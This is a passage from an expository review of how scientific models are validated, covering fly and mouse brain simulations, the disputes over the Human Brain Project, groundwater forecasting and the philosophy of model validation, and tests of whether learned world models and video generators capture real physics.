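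Two other predictions deserve more weight because a researcher would have guessed otherwise. The first concerned Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating them would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis but would not stop it from responding to strong sugar. Both parts of this prediction proved correct. The model also correctly predicted that neurons that sense bitter taste, by contrast, would block the response even to strong sugar.

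The second test involved two groups of touch neurons in the antennae, both of which make the fly groom. One group forms 103 synapses with a neuron further along the pathway, and the other forms 78 with the same neuron. Based on these counts alone, we would expect both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. This result is especially useful because the simple counting rule serves as a control and fails. In the model, the weaker group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody had tested this explanation in flies.

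The model's overall accuracy of 91 percent falls to 84 percent without the 106 activation experiments, where most answers were "no".

The model missed two neurons that it treats as inhibitory, Phantom and Tentacular. Phantom probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding circuit to act. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons start out silent. The model also missed a neuron called Usnea, which the team suspected of using neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model leaves out. When they blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Failed tests like these are useful because they may point to what a model is missing.

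### Showing a mouse images computed by a model

Experimenters can also perturb a brain by choosing what an animal sees. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used an inception loop, in which they designed images for particular neurons with a model and then showed those images to the same animal.

On the first day, researchers showed a mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each while recording from thousands of neurons in its visual cortex. Overnight, they trained a group of artificial neural networks to predict each neuron's response. For 100 photographs left out of training, the median correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.71, after adjusting for recording noise. They then used the networks to compute the image that should excite each neuron most, along with 20 more images that differed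 from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85 percent of that response. On the second day, they showed the mouse these images and recorded from the same neurons.

This is harder than predicting responses to more photographs. When a computer searches for images that a model predicts will strongly excite a neuron, it tends to find the model's mistakes as well as the neuron's real preferences, so a poor model is likely to produce images that barely excite the real neuron. Strong responses are also rare. When the team ran 41 million patches of natural images through the model, only 0.006 percent reached the level predicted for the computed images.

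Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the best image. The shortfall from the predicted 85 percent is too large to be chance, but small enough to show that the model had learned much of what these neurons respond to.

An image might excite a neuron simply because it resembles the best one, so the team also ran two kinds of control. They made random alterations to the best image and searched for natural patches close to it. Pixel by pixel, both kinds of control were more similar to the best image than any of the varied images were. But in 318 neurons, the altered images produced only 55 percent as much activity as the varied images, and the natural patches produced 63 percent as much, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the result.

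The team used the same approach to compare two accounts of what the neurons detect. In the first, a neuron responds to a preferred texture anywhere in the part of the scene it covers. Images based on this account produced only 31 percent of the response to the varied images. In the second, that part of the scene is split in two, and the neuron responds to a fixed pattern on one side and a texture that can shift on the other. Images based on this account reached 86 percent. Because the control here was a serious rival theory, its failure is more informative than the failure of a scrambled image.

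The inception loop is a strong test of whether a model can predict how these neurons respond to new images. It provides little evidence about how the mouse's brain produces the responses, because the artificial networks were not built from the wiring of the cortex. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the model is a good simulation but not an emulation. A researcher could reasonably use the model to choose images for the next experiment, but would need a different model and a different test to predict what happens when a drug silences the inhibitory cells.

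## Whether a model of nature can be validated at all, and for what purpose

Ding and colleagues could test their model of the mouse's visual cortex directly, because they could show its images to the same mice. But some scientists deny that any test can validate a model of a natural system. The best-known case for this view is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, two earth scientists and a philosopher. They were concerned with models of groundwater and rock, which officials were using to judge whether a site such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold radioactive waste. They thought that many biological and economic models, and models in artificial intelligence, could not be validated either.

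### Three premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Natural systems are open, so a model of one always depends on quantities and outside influences that nobody knows completely.
2. Model results are not unique, because more than one model can produce the same output.
3. A correct prediction does not prove the model behind it. To think so is to commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which has the form "if A, then B; B; therefore A".

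Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model in part but can never establish that it is true. They use "verification" to mean proof of truth, a much stronger standard than checking that a program solves its equations correctly. They call comparing a program's results with an exact solution "benchmarking".

They illustrate openness with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it did not allow for such an event. Groundwater models are also incomplete. They need the conductivity of the ground (how easily water passes through it) at every point, but measuring it everywhere would mean digging up the whole site. Modellers therefore measure it in only a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's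 cells.

Natural systems are open, but how much this matters depends on the prediction. The atmosphere is an open system, yet forecasters can compare each day's forecast with the weather that follows, so they know roughly how often they are wrong. Nobody can do this for a waste store that has to last thousands of years, while the geology of the site may change. Testing a model of an open system is therefore still useful, but the results apply only under limited conditions.

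The second premise describes degeneracy, which affects groundwater models too. Modellers usually know the water levels in wells best, and they adjust the conductivity until the model matches them. In the simplest case, the slope of the water table is q/K, where q is the flow through each square metre of ground and K is the conductivity. With both in metres a day, a flow of 0.01 and a conductivity of 10 give a slope of 0.001, and so do a flow of 0.02 and a conductivity of 20, so both models match the wells perfectly. But if water fills a fifth of the ground's volume, it moves through the pores at q/0.2, which is 5 centimetres a day in the first model and 10 in the second. A pollutant would take about 55 years to travel a kilometre in the first model and 27 in the second.

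As with brain models, this matters only if the models disagree about the prediction someone needs. Both of these models predict that doubling the flow will double the slope, so choosing between them doesn't change that prediction.

The third premise is logically correct, but it rules out only proof, not good evidence. A visitor who finds the writer at home cannot deduce that it is raining, but may still have good evidence of rain. That evidence is stronger if the writer rarely stays home on dry days, just as a test is stronger if inadequate models rarely pass it. Oreskes and colleagues accept that more numerous and more varied matches with observations make a model more probable.

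They treat a failed prediction as more decisive, since it shows that something in the model is wrong. But the error may lie in the equations or in the input data, and they admit that there is often no simple way to tell which. If a groundwater forecast fails because farmers pumped more water than expected, the equations may still be sound.

### How groundwater forecasts turned out

The hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) reached a similar conclusion from experience with real models. In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, they argue that scientists can test and invalidate a groundwater model but never validate it, and they give three cases in which calibration did not lead to a unique solution.

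In the upper Coachella Valley in California, a programme was adding water from the Colorado River to the ground. Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, re-examined the valley using data collected since a 1978 modelling study. Well records showed several zones that differ in how easily water passes through them, and the river water seemed to have raised the concentration of dissolved solids. They simulated the concentrations with a standard version of the model, and again assuming that the dissolved material moved only through the top fifth of the aquifer. A model can match water levels well without showing which of these versions is right.

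A *post-audit* compares an old forecast with what happened. In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (1986), Konikow checked a ten-year forecast of water levels in central Arizona. The forecast came from a groundwater model calibrated on data from 1923 to 1964. Oreskes and colleagues cite this study among those showing that models that match the past well often predict the future very badly. They also cite a review of five post-audits, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, the modellers had misunderstood how the system worked or had not foreseen a change in conditions. In several cases, they had calibrated the model on too short a period.

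Five models are a small sample, but these results are a better reason for caution than the logical argument, because they show how often a good fit misled people. The usual safeguard was also weaker than it looked. Many hydrologists calibrated a model on the first part of their data and tested it on the second, but according to Oreskes and colleagues, the model nearly always failed the test and needed more tuning, which turned the test data into calibration data.

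### What "validated" has to mean

Oreskes and colleagues accept that their argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, so by their standard nobody can verify Newton's law of gravitation. The law is slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit, yet engineers rely on it to steer spacecraft. Because the argument applies equally to Newton's law and a ten-year groundwater forecast, it cannot help an official decide which to trust. The useful differences are matters of degree, such as how many parameters the modeller could adjust, how hard the tests were, and how far the new use lies from the tested conditions. Oreskes and colleagues themselves recommend grading a model's fit as excellent, good, fair or poor.

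Part of the dispute is about the word "validated". The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and the argument against validation succeeds under that definition. But "valid" can mean "legitimate" rather than "true", as Oreskes and colleagues point out with the example of a valid contract. A model that has passed a test against held-out data for a stated use is valid in that sense.

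Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, object that the public will take "validated" to mean "correct", whatever caveats scientists attach. This is a good reason to state the model's use and error every time, especially in a press release. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the USGS told its modellers to use terms such as "model testing" and "history matching" instead, and added that the choice of term does not change how much confidence a model deserves.

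### Adequacy for a purpose

Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) gives the main philosophical reply. Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that "confirming the model" is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know from the start that a model is false as a whole, because they deliberately simplified it. They can instead test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

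She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if that use is very likely to achieve the purpose. The second definition is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, since a poor model can succeed once.

A claim of adequacy has to state the use, the error that users can tolerate, and the range of conditions. Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. The use is to predict whether the sea will exceed a hazardous level at certain places on the US coast. The tolerated error is how often such a prediction may be wrong. The conditions include a forecast period of 48 hours, trained forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, their usual methods, and a climate like today's. If the forecasters start from poorer data or the climate changes, the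 model may no longer be adequate, even though nobody has altered it.

Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose also changes what counts as a fault. A model with two large errors that reliably cancel can be adequate for a prediction. The Blue Brain rule of fixing each parameter at its own level, by contrast, is meant to prevent such compensation. A very accurate model can be inadequate if its equations are too complex for its users to learn anything from. Scientists can also reject a model for one purpose and keep it for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating some other quantities.

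The best test is to try the model in a random sample of its intended uses. Suppose all 30 forecasts in the sample fall within the tolerated error. A model that failed one time in ten would produce this result only about 4 percent of the time, so the tested model's failure rate is probably below 10 percent. This is ordinary statistical evidence and does not require the model to be true.

Someone still has to decide how much error is tolerable. Modellers at Yucca Mountain proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues replied in 1994 that this assumes the regulations are adequate. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that assessing a model for a purpose must consider goals other than knowledge. A storm-surge forecaster, for instance, has to weigh the harm of a needless evacuation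 against the harm of a flooded town. Measurements alone cannot settle how much error is tolerable, but a model's makers can at least report who decided and how.

### A new use is a new prediction

People often need simulations for situations in which they cannot test them directly. Parker gives the example of a model that predicts how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. A direct test would require an accident, so scientists test the model on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model would work at the reactor.

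The claim that the model will be adequate near the reactor is a prediction about an open system, so it can fail for the reasons Oreskes and colleagues gave, including the possibility that the earlier successes had some other explanation. For example, both groundwater models adequately predict the slope of the water table, but at least one is badly wrong about the speed of a pollutant. The original problem therefore remains when a model is judged by its adequacy for a purpose, but the modeller has a smaller claim to support than that the model is true. They can support it by giving reasons to think that whatever made the model work before will also hold in the new case.

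Modellers often leave this step out. *Valid Now. Valid Later?*, a conference abstract on groundwater, warns that many of them never re-examine a model once they have calibrated and checked it and started making predictions. Even careful work can leave a gap, as in Parker's main real-world example, where researchers used a model of the Rhine delta to compare water policies up to the end of the century. They checked the model against past years and asked experts whether its responses to changes such as different dikes were plausible. They then judged it adequate without explaining why those checks were enough.

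One objection to Parker's view is that it demands too much, since scientists may never learn whether a climate model is adequate for predicting warming to within a given margin. She replies that they can choose an easier purpose, such as showing what might happen. This avoids overclaiming, but an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall will get more help from an estimate with a known error than from knowing what might happen.

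Validating a model for a purpose is also difficult when its makers do not know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. Her argument concerns models of data, but large brain simulations raise the same problem when their makers offer them as a general resource for the field.

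### What was the simulated brain for?

Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005, and in 2009 he promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, a European programme with a planned budget of €1 billion, began in 2013 with Markram as its coordinator. The critics' most important objection to the two projects, as far as validation is concerned, was that nobody had said what would count as success.

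The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made this objection in a book excerpt published as Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Markram had written an angry letter calling a rival team's "cat brain" simulation a scam. Seung thought the accusation cast doubt on Markram's own work too, because anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim the result is like a brain. A finished simulation might be tested on whether it can pass for a particular individual, but that test is useless while the simulation is still far from the real thing and researchers need to know whether they are moving in the right direction. Seung added that without a connectome of the cortex, the modellers had to assume that neurons connect at random where their branches meet.

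In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) objected that the project's simulations had no precise biological hypotheses to test. Supporters had compared the project with the Human Genome Project, which biologists also criticised at first, and with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and that CERN's instruments collect new data to test carefully constructed hypotheses. But the Human Brain Project was cutting back its experimental work. They thought it would at best waste time and money to feed simulations from a huge database without a repeated cycle of hypothesis and experiment to correct them.

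In July 2014, European neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, which had more than 750 signatures by September. They wrote that an "overly narrow approach" created a significant risk of failure, and questioned the project's goals, openness and management. They threatened to boycott its partner projects unless the Commission held a proper review or moved the money to broader neuroscience. The letter is good evidence that many experts distrusted the project, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could validate the simulations, because it dealt mainly with management and funding.

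The project's members answered that their fundamental objective was to serve the neuroscience, medical and computing communities, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. By Parker's standard, this objective cannot yet be tested, because it doesn't specify a particular use or how much error is acceptable.

Five years later, *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* (Stiefel and Brooks, 2019) again put the missing hypothesis first among four obstacles. The others were the lack of data to set the parameters, the difficulty of relating different levels of the nervous system, and the close fit between an animal's brain and its way of life. The first obstacle is so serious, Miłkowski (2015) explains in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, because modellers cannot tell which details matter or which data to compare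 with the output until they say which phenomenon they want to explain. He contrasts Blue Brain with Spaun, a model with 2.5 million neurons that has much less biological detail but explains how a brain might perform eight specific tasks, each of which researchers can check separately.

This criticism fits the projects' early promises better than their later work. Isbister and colleagues recreated five laboratory experiments in the 2026 model, and each experiment gave them a specific phenomenon to compare with the simulation. But they chose the experiments for a model whose design did not depend on any one of them, and a model built to explain just one might have needed far less detail.

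### A tool for testing many models

The defenders' best reply is that critics confuse a tool with a hypothesis. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by members of the Human Brain Project, distinguishes a *model*, which is a set of equations with all parameters specified, from a *simulator*, the software that runs it. The paper compares simulators to calculus. Newton needed calculus to work out which orbits followed from his law of gravitation, but calculus was not part of the law. If the orbits had come out wrong, he could have tried another law and still used calculus.

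On this view, each model of a brain network is a hypothesis, and a simulator should be able to run many of them. Einevoll and colleagues propose a "biological imitation game" that ranks models by how well their predictions match recordings. They expect many models to tie for the lead and new experiments to shrink that group. They admit that nobody has settled the rules. Researchers could compare the exact timing of spikes, for example, or only the average firing rates of whole populations, and the choice could affect which models lead.

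The comparison with calculus works for general simulators such as NEST, which need verification more than validation, but not for the Blue Brain models, which are particular hypotheses about cortex. Newton's law also had one constant, whereas a cortical model has thousands of parameters that modelers can adjust after a failure. The imitation game needs a steady supply of new experiments, and Frégnac and Laurent accused the Human Brain Project's leaders of cutting the project's experimental work.

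Markram also described the simulation as a test bed. In a 2011 interview with *Science*, he said that his team was building a facility for making brain models rather than a single model. He compared it to a large telescope or a hospital scanner, which scientists would book for half a day to test a hypothesis. But a telescope collects light from real stars and can reveal something that no theory predicts, whereas a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, although those consequences may still surprise its makers.

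Critics object that building a simulated brain as a test bed requires the knowledge the test bed is meant to supply. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Nautilus that modellers would have to estimate or "make up" many details, so the result would be as complex as a brain, "but wrong". The same article criticised Markram's plan to test drugs on simulated brains. To simulate a brain disease, the modeller has to know what goes wrong in a patient's cells, which for many diseases is what researchers are trying to find out.

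The charge is convincing for drug trials but too strong as a general rule. In the early 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre responds to voltage. They used a hand-operated calculating machine to predict the speed and shape of a spike travelling along the fibre. From what they knew about the parts, they learned something new about the whole, which they could compare with real spikes. This worked because they had measured the relevant parts well. Einevoll and colleagues concede that for brain networks, data on the strength and plasticity of synapses are still so scarce that the first large models can only be "plausible skeleton models".

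Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, takes a middle position. He led part of the Human Brain Project and defends Markram's ambition, but he accepts that validation is still a major problem for all of neuroscience. He was unimpressed when people presented travelling waves of activity in the Blue Brain simulation as an early success, because most theorists can derive such waves with pencil and paper. He does not regard degeneracy as fatal, and thinks models should include the range of settings that keep a brain healthy, since this range helps explain how brains withstand injury.

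Jirsa also doubts that models can be validated against behaviour, except perhaps in simple animals with fixed reflexes, because scientists still lack a good way to define and measure it. He would rather look for practical uses. His example is Epinov, a clinical trial that uses models of individual patients' brains to predict and improve the results of epilepsy surgery. This meets Parker's demand for a named use, and surgeons can see whether patients still have seizures. But success would support the trial's models, not the Blue Brain model of a rat's cortex.

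### What each side would accept as success

The critics and defenders have described different kinds of success, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Who | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Seung | A way to measure progress early on, and eventually a simulation that passes for a particular individual |
| Frégnac and Laurent | Simulations that test precise hypotheses and change in response to new experiments |
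| Stiefel and Brooks | A simulation with a clear hypothesis that helps explain an animal's behaviour |
| Markram | A facility where other scientists test their own hypotheses |
| Einevoll and colleagues | Models that predict many kinds of recording, and a shrinking group of leading candidates |
| Jirsa | Models that are useful for diagnosis or treatment, such as planning epilepsy surgery |

Markram's criterion is the weakest test of validity, because hundreds of scientists could book time on a wrong model. Frégnac and Laurent's criterion is similar to Einevoll and colleagues', since both require hypotheses that experiments can reject. The two groups differ mainly over whether to build the general tool before anyone has a precise question for it.

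Einevoll and colleagues suggest a contest that could satisfy both. In one theory, the visual cortex mainly passes signals forward through a series of feature detectors. In another, called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its input and uses feedback to update those predictions. Modellers could build a version of each, publish its predictions for a recording nobody has made yet, and state in advance how large an error would count as failure.

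## When accurate predictions hide a wrong model of the world

The models of cortex and groundwater described so far contain mechanisms that their makers chose, such as rules for how neurons fire or water flows. A world model instead learns rules from recordings, such as how a cup slides or a ball falls. Developers therefore have no equations to inspect and usually judge the model by its predictions. Those predictions can be very accurate even when the model is wrong about the system that produces the data.

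### Training on one step, predicting a hundred

The training data are long sequences of observations, such as camera images, together with the actions taken between them. Many world models first compress each image into a list of numbers, z. In the common design that *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes, a network F receives the current numbers and the current action a, and predicts the next numbers:

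ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)

Training adjusts F to minimize the squared difference between ẑₜ₊₁ and the real zₜ₊₁. To predict further ahead, the user runs a *rollout*, feeding each prediction back into F, so that ẑₜ₊₂ = F(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁). In training, F received real observations at every step, but in a rollout it receives its own predictions from the second step on, including their errors.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the result compounding error. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

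ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε × (Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is 1, the sum is ε × H. The table shows this limit for a model that misplaces a cup by up to 1 millimetre per step.

| L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 mm | 8 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 1 mm | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 1 mm | 13 mm | 2,610 mm |

L is below 1 when small differences shrink, as they do for a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl, and above 1 when they grow, as they do for a stick balanced on end. The error totals are worst cases. With L at 1 and errors in random directions, the total after 100 steps would typically be about 10 millimetres. All three models are equally accurate over one step, and they still look much alike after ten.

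Actual world models behave similarly. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared three models by replaying the same 100 robot actions through each. Their images were similar in quality early on, but by step 100 those from a model in the style of LeWorldModel were severely corrupted in all three test sequences. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one model's error was fairly low in the short term but grew exponentially over longer rollouts, while three other models degraded less. For a spinning object, the error eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest.

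Several remedies reduce the errors that accumulate over long predictions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained a network on planetary orbits, gave it 50 positions and let it generate the next 50. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to correct imperfect inputs and its orbits became much more stable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) limits how far a prediction can move in each step, so the possible error grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. This prevents runaway predictions but doesn't make them accurate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no remedy so far eliminates the problem.

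### Legal moves from a program that ignores the board

A model can predict accurately, even over many steps, without having captured the structure that generates the data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a simple game in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and may choose any column that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. It would score nearly perfectly on a test that only counts legal moves. Very different mechanisms fit the same data here, as they do in the neural circuits that share a rhythm.

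Vafa and colleagues then tested trained networks on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained the shortest routes, a second contained the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. They wrote each route as a line of text giving the start, the destination and the compass direction of every move. They trained a separate transformer, the type of network behind language models, on each set to predict the next direction.

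Nearly 100 percent of the predicted next turns were legal. For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, 96 to 99 percent of complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

The team's two further tests are based on which route histories should count as equivalent. The moves a taxi can make next depend on its position and destination, not on how it got there.

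- **Compression:** two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. If a network permits a left turn for a taxi that went north then east, but forbids it for one that reached the same corner by going east then north, it isn't treating the corner as one place.
- **Distinction:** two routes that lead to different situations should allow different continuations. The test checks whether the network permits the sequences of moves that are legal in one situation and forbids them in the other.

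A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability of at least 1 percent. The team also introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to continue to the destination from there.

| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
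|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-route network's low distinction score is partly due to its training, which didn't reward giving any probability to legal but roundabout moves. The detours are a more practical test, and the network did badly on them. Its training routes averaged about 40 entries, so if each move had a 1 percent chance of being replaced, roughly a third of routes would contain a replaced move. When the team used the legal move that the network rated least likely as the replacement, 34 percent of routes failed. One unexpected turn seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that contained one.

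To draw the map implied by the random-walk network, the team collected its routes between 6,400 pairs of places. An algorithm then connected the real intersections, adding false streets only when it could not otherwise follow the directions. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the false streets.

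However, the network with this strange map also coped best with detours. For a driver who only wants directions, the detour results matter more than the map. The random-walk network had the most training data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. But the network trained on altered street lengths had 31 million routes and handled detours no better than the shortest-route network, which suggests that the variety of routes mattered more than their number.

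### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had also learned the force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on the planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match). Its squared error was about 2,000 times larger a hundred steps ahead than one step ahead, but still a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

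The team then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new information.

1. They chose the structure to test for. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the *state*, which determines what happens next.
2. They created 100 small datasets. Each contained 100 examples labelled with a number computed from the state by a simple formula, with a different formula for each dataset.
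3. They took a fresh copy of the trained network for each dataset and trained it a little further to predict the labels.
4. They gave all 100 copies the same new orbits and measured how similar the copies' outputs were for each pair of inputs.
5. They compared these similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state.

A small dataset can be extended to new cases in many ways, so step 4 has no single correct answer. But a network that generalises using Newton's state should give similar outputs for planets in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

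In a second experiment, the team trained the network further on examples of gravitational force, then ran a program that searches for a formula to match the network's outputs. The correct formula is Newton's law, F = G × m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance or on the second mass. When given the oracle's outputs, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

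The program returns a formula for any set of numbers, so these results mainly suggest that the network's outputs follow no simple law of force. The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. The oracle received the planet's mass, but the network could not infer it from the positions, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. The team partly made up for this by giving the network the true force at two moments in each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

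Liu and colleagues argue that the design of the network caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. They checked which quantities they could calculate from the network's internal activity with a linear formula.

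| Past positions | Fit for force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's method needs only a planet's location and velocity, which two positions provide. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. The ellipse method predicted future positions more accurately because a long history averages out noise.

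This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, but the evidence that it *uses* the force is weaker. In the taxi experiment, the team could read the current intersection from the networks' internal activity more than 90 percent of the time, even though the same networks did poorly on compression. Liu and colleagues also gave every solar system the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but did not test this. Knocking the planet onto a new orbit would be a good test, because the two most recent positions would soon both come from the new orbit, while most of a 100-position history would still come from the old one.

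### Realism, physics and response to actions

Video world models face less tidy problems than orbits, and three properties matter for their use:

- A video *looks realistic* if its images are sharp and steady and its objects don't flicker or vanish.
- It *obeys physics* if things move as they would in reality.
- It *responds correctly to actions* if a different push or command leads to the right difference in what happens.

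A simulated ball that falls smoothly at the wrong acceleration looks plausible but violates physics. A video of a robot grasping a cup can also look natural yet fail to follow the command, if the command was to open the hand.

In *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026), experts examined videos of physical processes generated by five leading models and found at least one physical glitch in 83.3 percent of the third-person videos and 93.5 percent of the first-person ones. A single glitch may not matter for a given use, so the size of the errors is more informative than the share of videos that contain one.

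Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, tested whether videos from eight models obey physical laws in 40 simple experiments. Their software tracks objects on the screen and compares ratios with physical laws. For example, an object falling from rest should fall four times as far in twice the time, whatever the scale of the image. Physics makes up 85 percent of a video's score and visual consistency 15 percent. The best model, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100.

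The difference between realism and physics was clearest for free fall. Every video passed the consistency check, which requires at least 80 out of 100, but the average overall score was 26.61. Consistency alone must have contributed 12 to 15 of those points, so the average physics score was only about 14 to 17 out of 100. All eight models scored above 93 on showing liquid at equal heights in connected vessels. To check the software, the team ran it on 480 animations they had drawn to follow the laws, and these averaged 97.53 for physics. The software therefore measures clean animations well, though generated video is harder to track.

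The most recent of these tests, *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026), also varies the starting conditions. It scored eight models on whether an event was plausible, whether a change in the set-up had the right effect, and whether measurements agreed with the physical law. The first two scores can differ a great deal. In optics, Pyramid Flow scored 3.00 out of 5 for plausibility, slightly above MiniMax-H3's 2.93. But when the set-up changed, for instance when the incoming ray of light was altered, Pyramid Flow scored 0 out of 1 for getting the effect right and MiniMax-H3 scored 0.40.

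Even the two strongest models, MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5, tended to make objects in the same scene behave too much alike. Cui and colleagues measured this by dividing the logarithm of the observed ratio between two objects by the logarithm of the correct ratio, so a score of 1 means the full difference is present. The median score was 0.168 for MiniMax-H3 and 0.330 for Seedance 2.5. If one pendulum is four times as long as another, each swing should take twice as long. At the median scores, it would take only 2^0.168 = 1.12 times as long for MiniMax-H3 and 2^0.330 = 1.26 times as long for Seedance 2.5. A viewer would see the longer pendulum swing more slowly and might not notice that the difference was too small.

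Models that respond to continuous control can fail in other ways. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested models by steering through their generated worlds with keyboard commands for 10 to 60 seconds. Some models moved in the commanded direction but went straight through solid obstacles. Others failed to respond to a keystroke and then overcompensated, so the overall path was reasonable even though the response at each moment was wrong. Many also generated different scenery when the user returned to a place.

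When a world model is used for robots, showing an action succeeding when it should fail is a particularly harmful error. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that this error misleads both the training and testing of policies, and describes MiraBench, a benchmark that includes actions that should fail. *World-in-World* (2025) placed world models inside agents that had to complete tasks, and found that visual quality did not guarantee success and that control over what the model generated mattered more. In *WorldArena* (2026), general-purpose video models did best mainly on visual quality, while models built for robots did better on interaction.

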